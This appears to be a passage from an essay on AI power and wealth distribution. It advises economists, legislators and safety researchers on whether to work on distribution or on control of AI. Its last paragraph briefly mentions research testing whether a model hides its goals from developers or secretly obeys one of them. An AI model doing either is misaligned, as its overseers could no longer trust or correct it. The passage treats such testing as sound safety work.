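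The debate's effect on the AI race depends on what people say. A post that tells readers they have three years to get rich may send talented people to AI companies. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that nobody needs to join one to avoid becoming a serf, because its employees' main advantage is their shares. Anyone with savings can buy shares in Google, or in Amazon and Microsoft, which own parts of Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers persuaded by this have less reason to join an AI company. A technical paper on who would bear a tax on computing power probably has no effect on the race.

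### What this means for different people

An economist should probably work on distribution, because the table's values of *e* are for an average researcher and hers would differ. If she would be only a tenth as effective as the average researcher at work on control, distribution is the better choice for her despite the ratio of six. Forethought also expects personal fit to determine many career choices.

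She can still choose topics that bear on control. Research would be valuable on who should vote the shares of a public wealth fund, or on what terms would let investors finance an AI company without gaining control of it. Anthropic also points out that there is little evidence on who would end up paying various taxes on AI. Another model of wealth shares in the year 3000 would probably add less, because its results would depend on saving rates and legal rules that nobody can yet observe.

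A legislator doesn't have to pick one problem for a whole career, but she has little committee time and few colleagues willing to take a political risk. Because voters worry about jobs, other politicians will probably take up unemployment pay and dividends without her. She could add more by checking how each of their bills would affect who controls AI, and by opposing any that gave one official command of both the AI and the money.

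She should spend most of her political capital on rules where a later parliament couldn't repair a mistake, such as limits on whom military AI obeys. Some measures on ownership take little political capital, so she can support those too. For example, Anthropic proposes letting more Americans have government-backed capital accounts and allowing the accounts to hold more than index funds.

Safety researchers should normally keep working on control, which is short of people like them. But the debate about distribution gives them a reason to change what they look for. Those who already test whether a model hides its goals from its developers could use many of the same methods to test whether it secretly obeys one of those developers.
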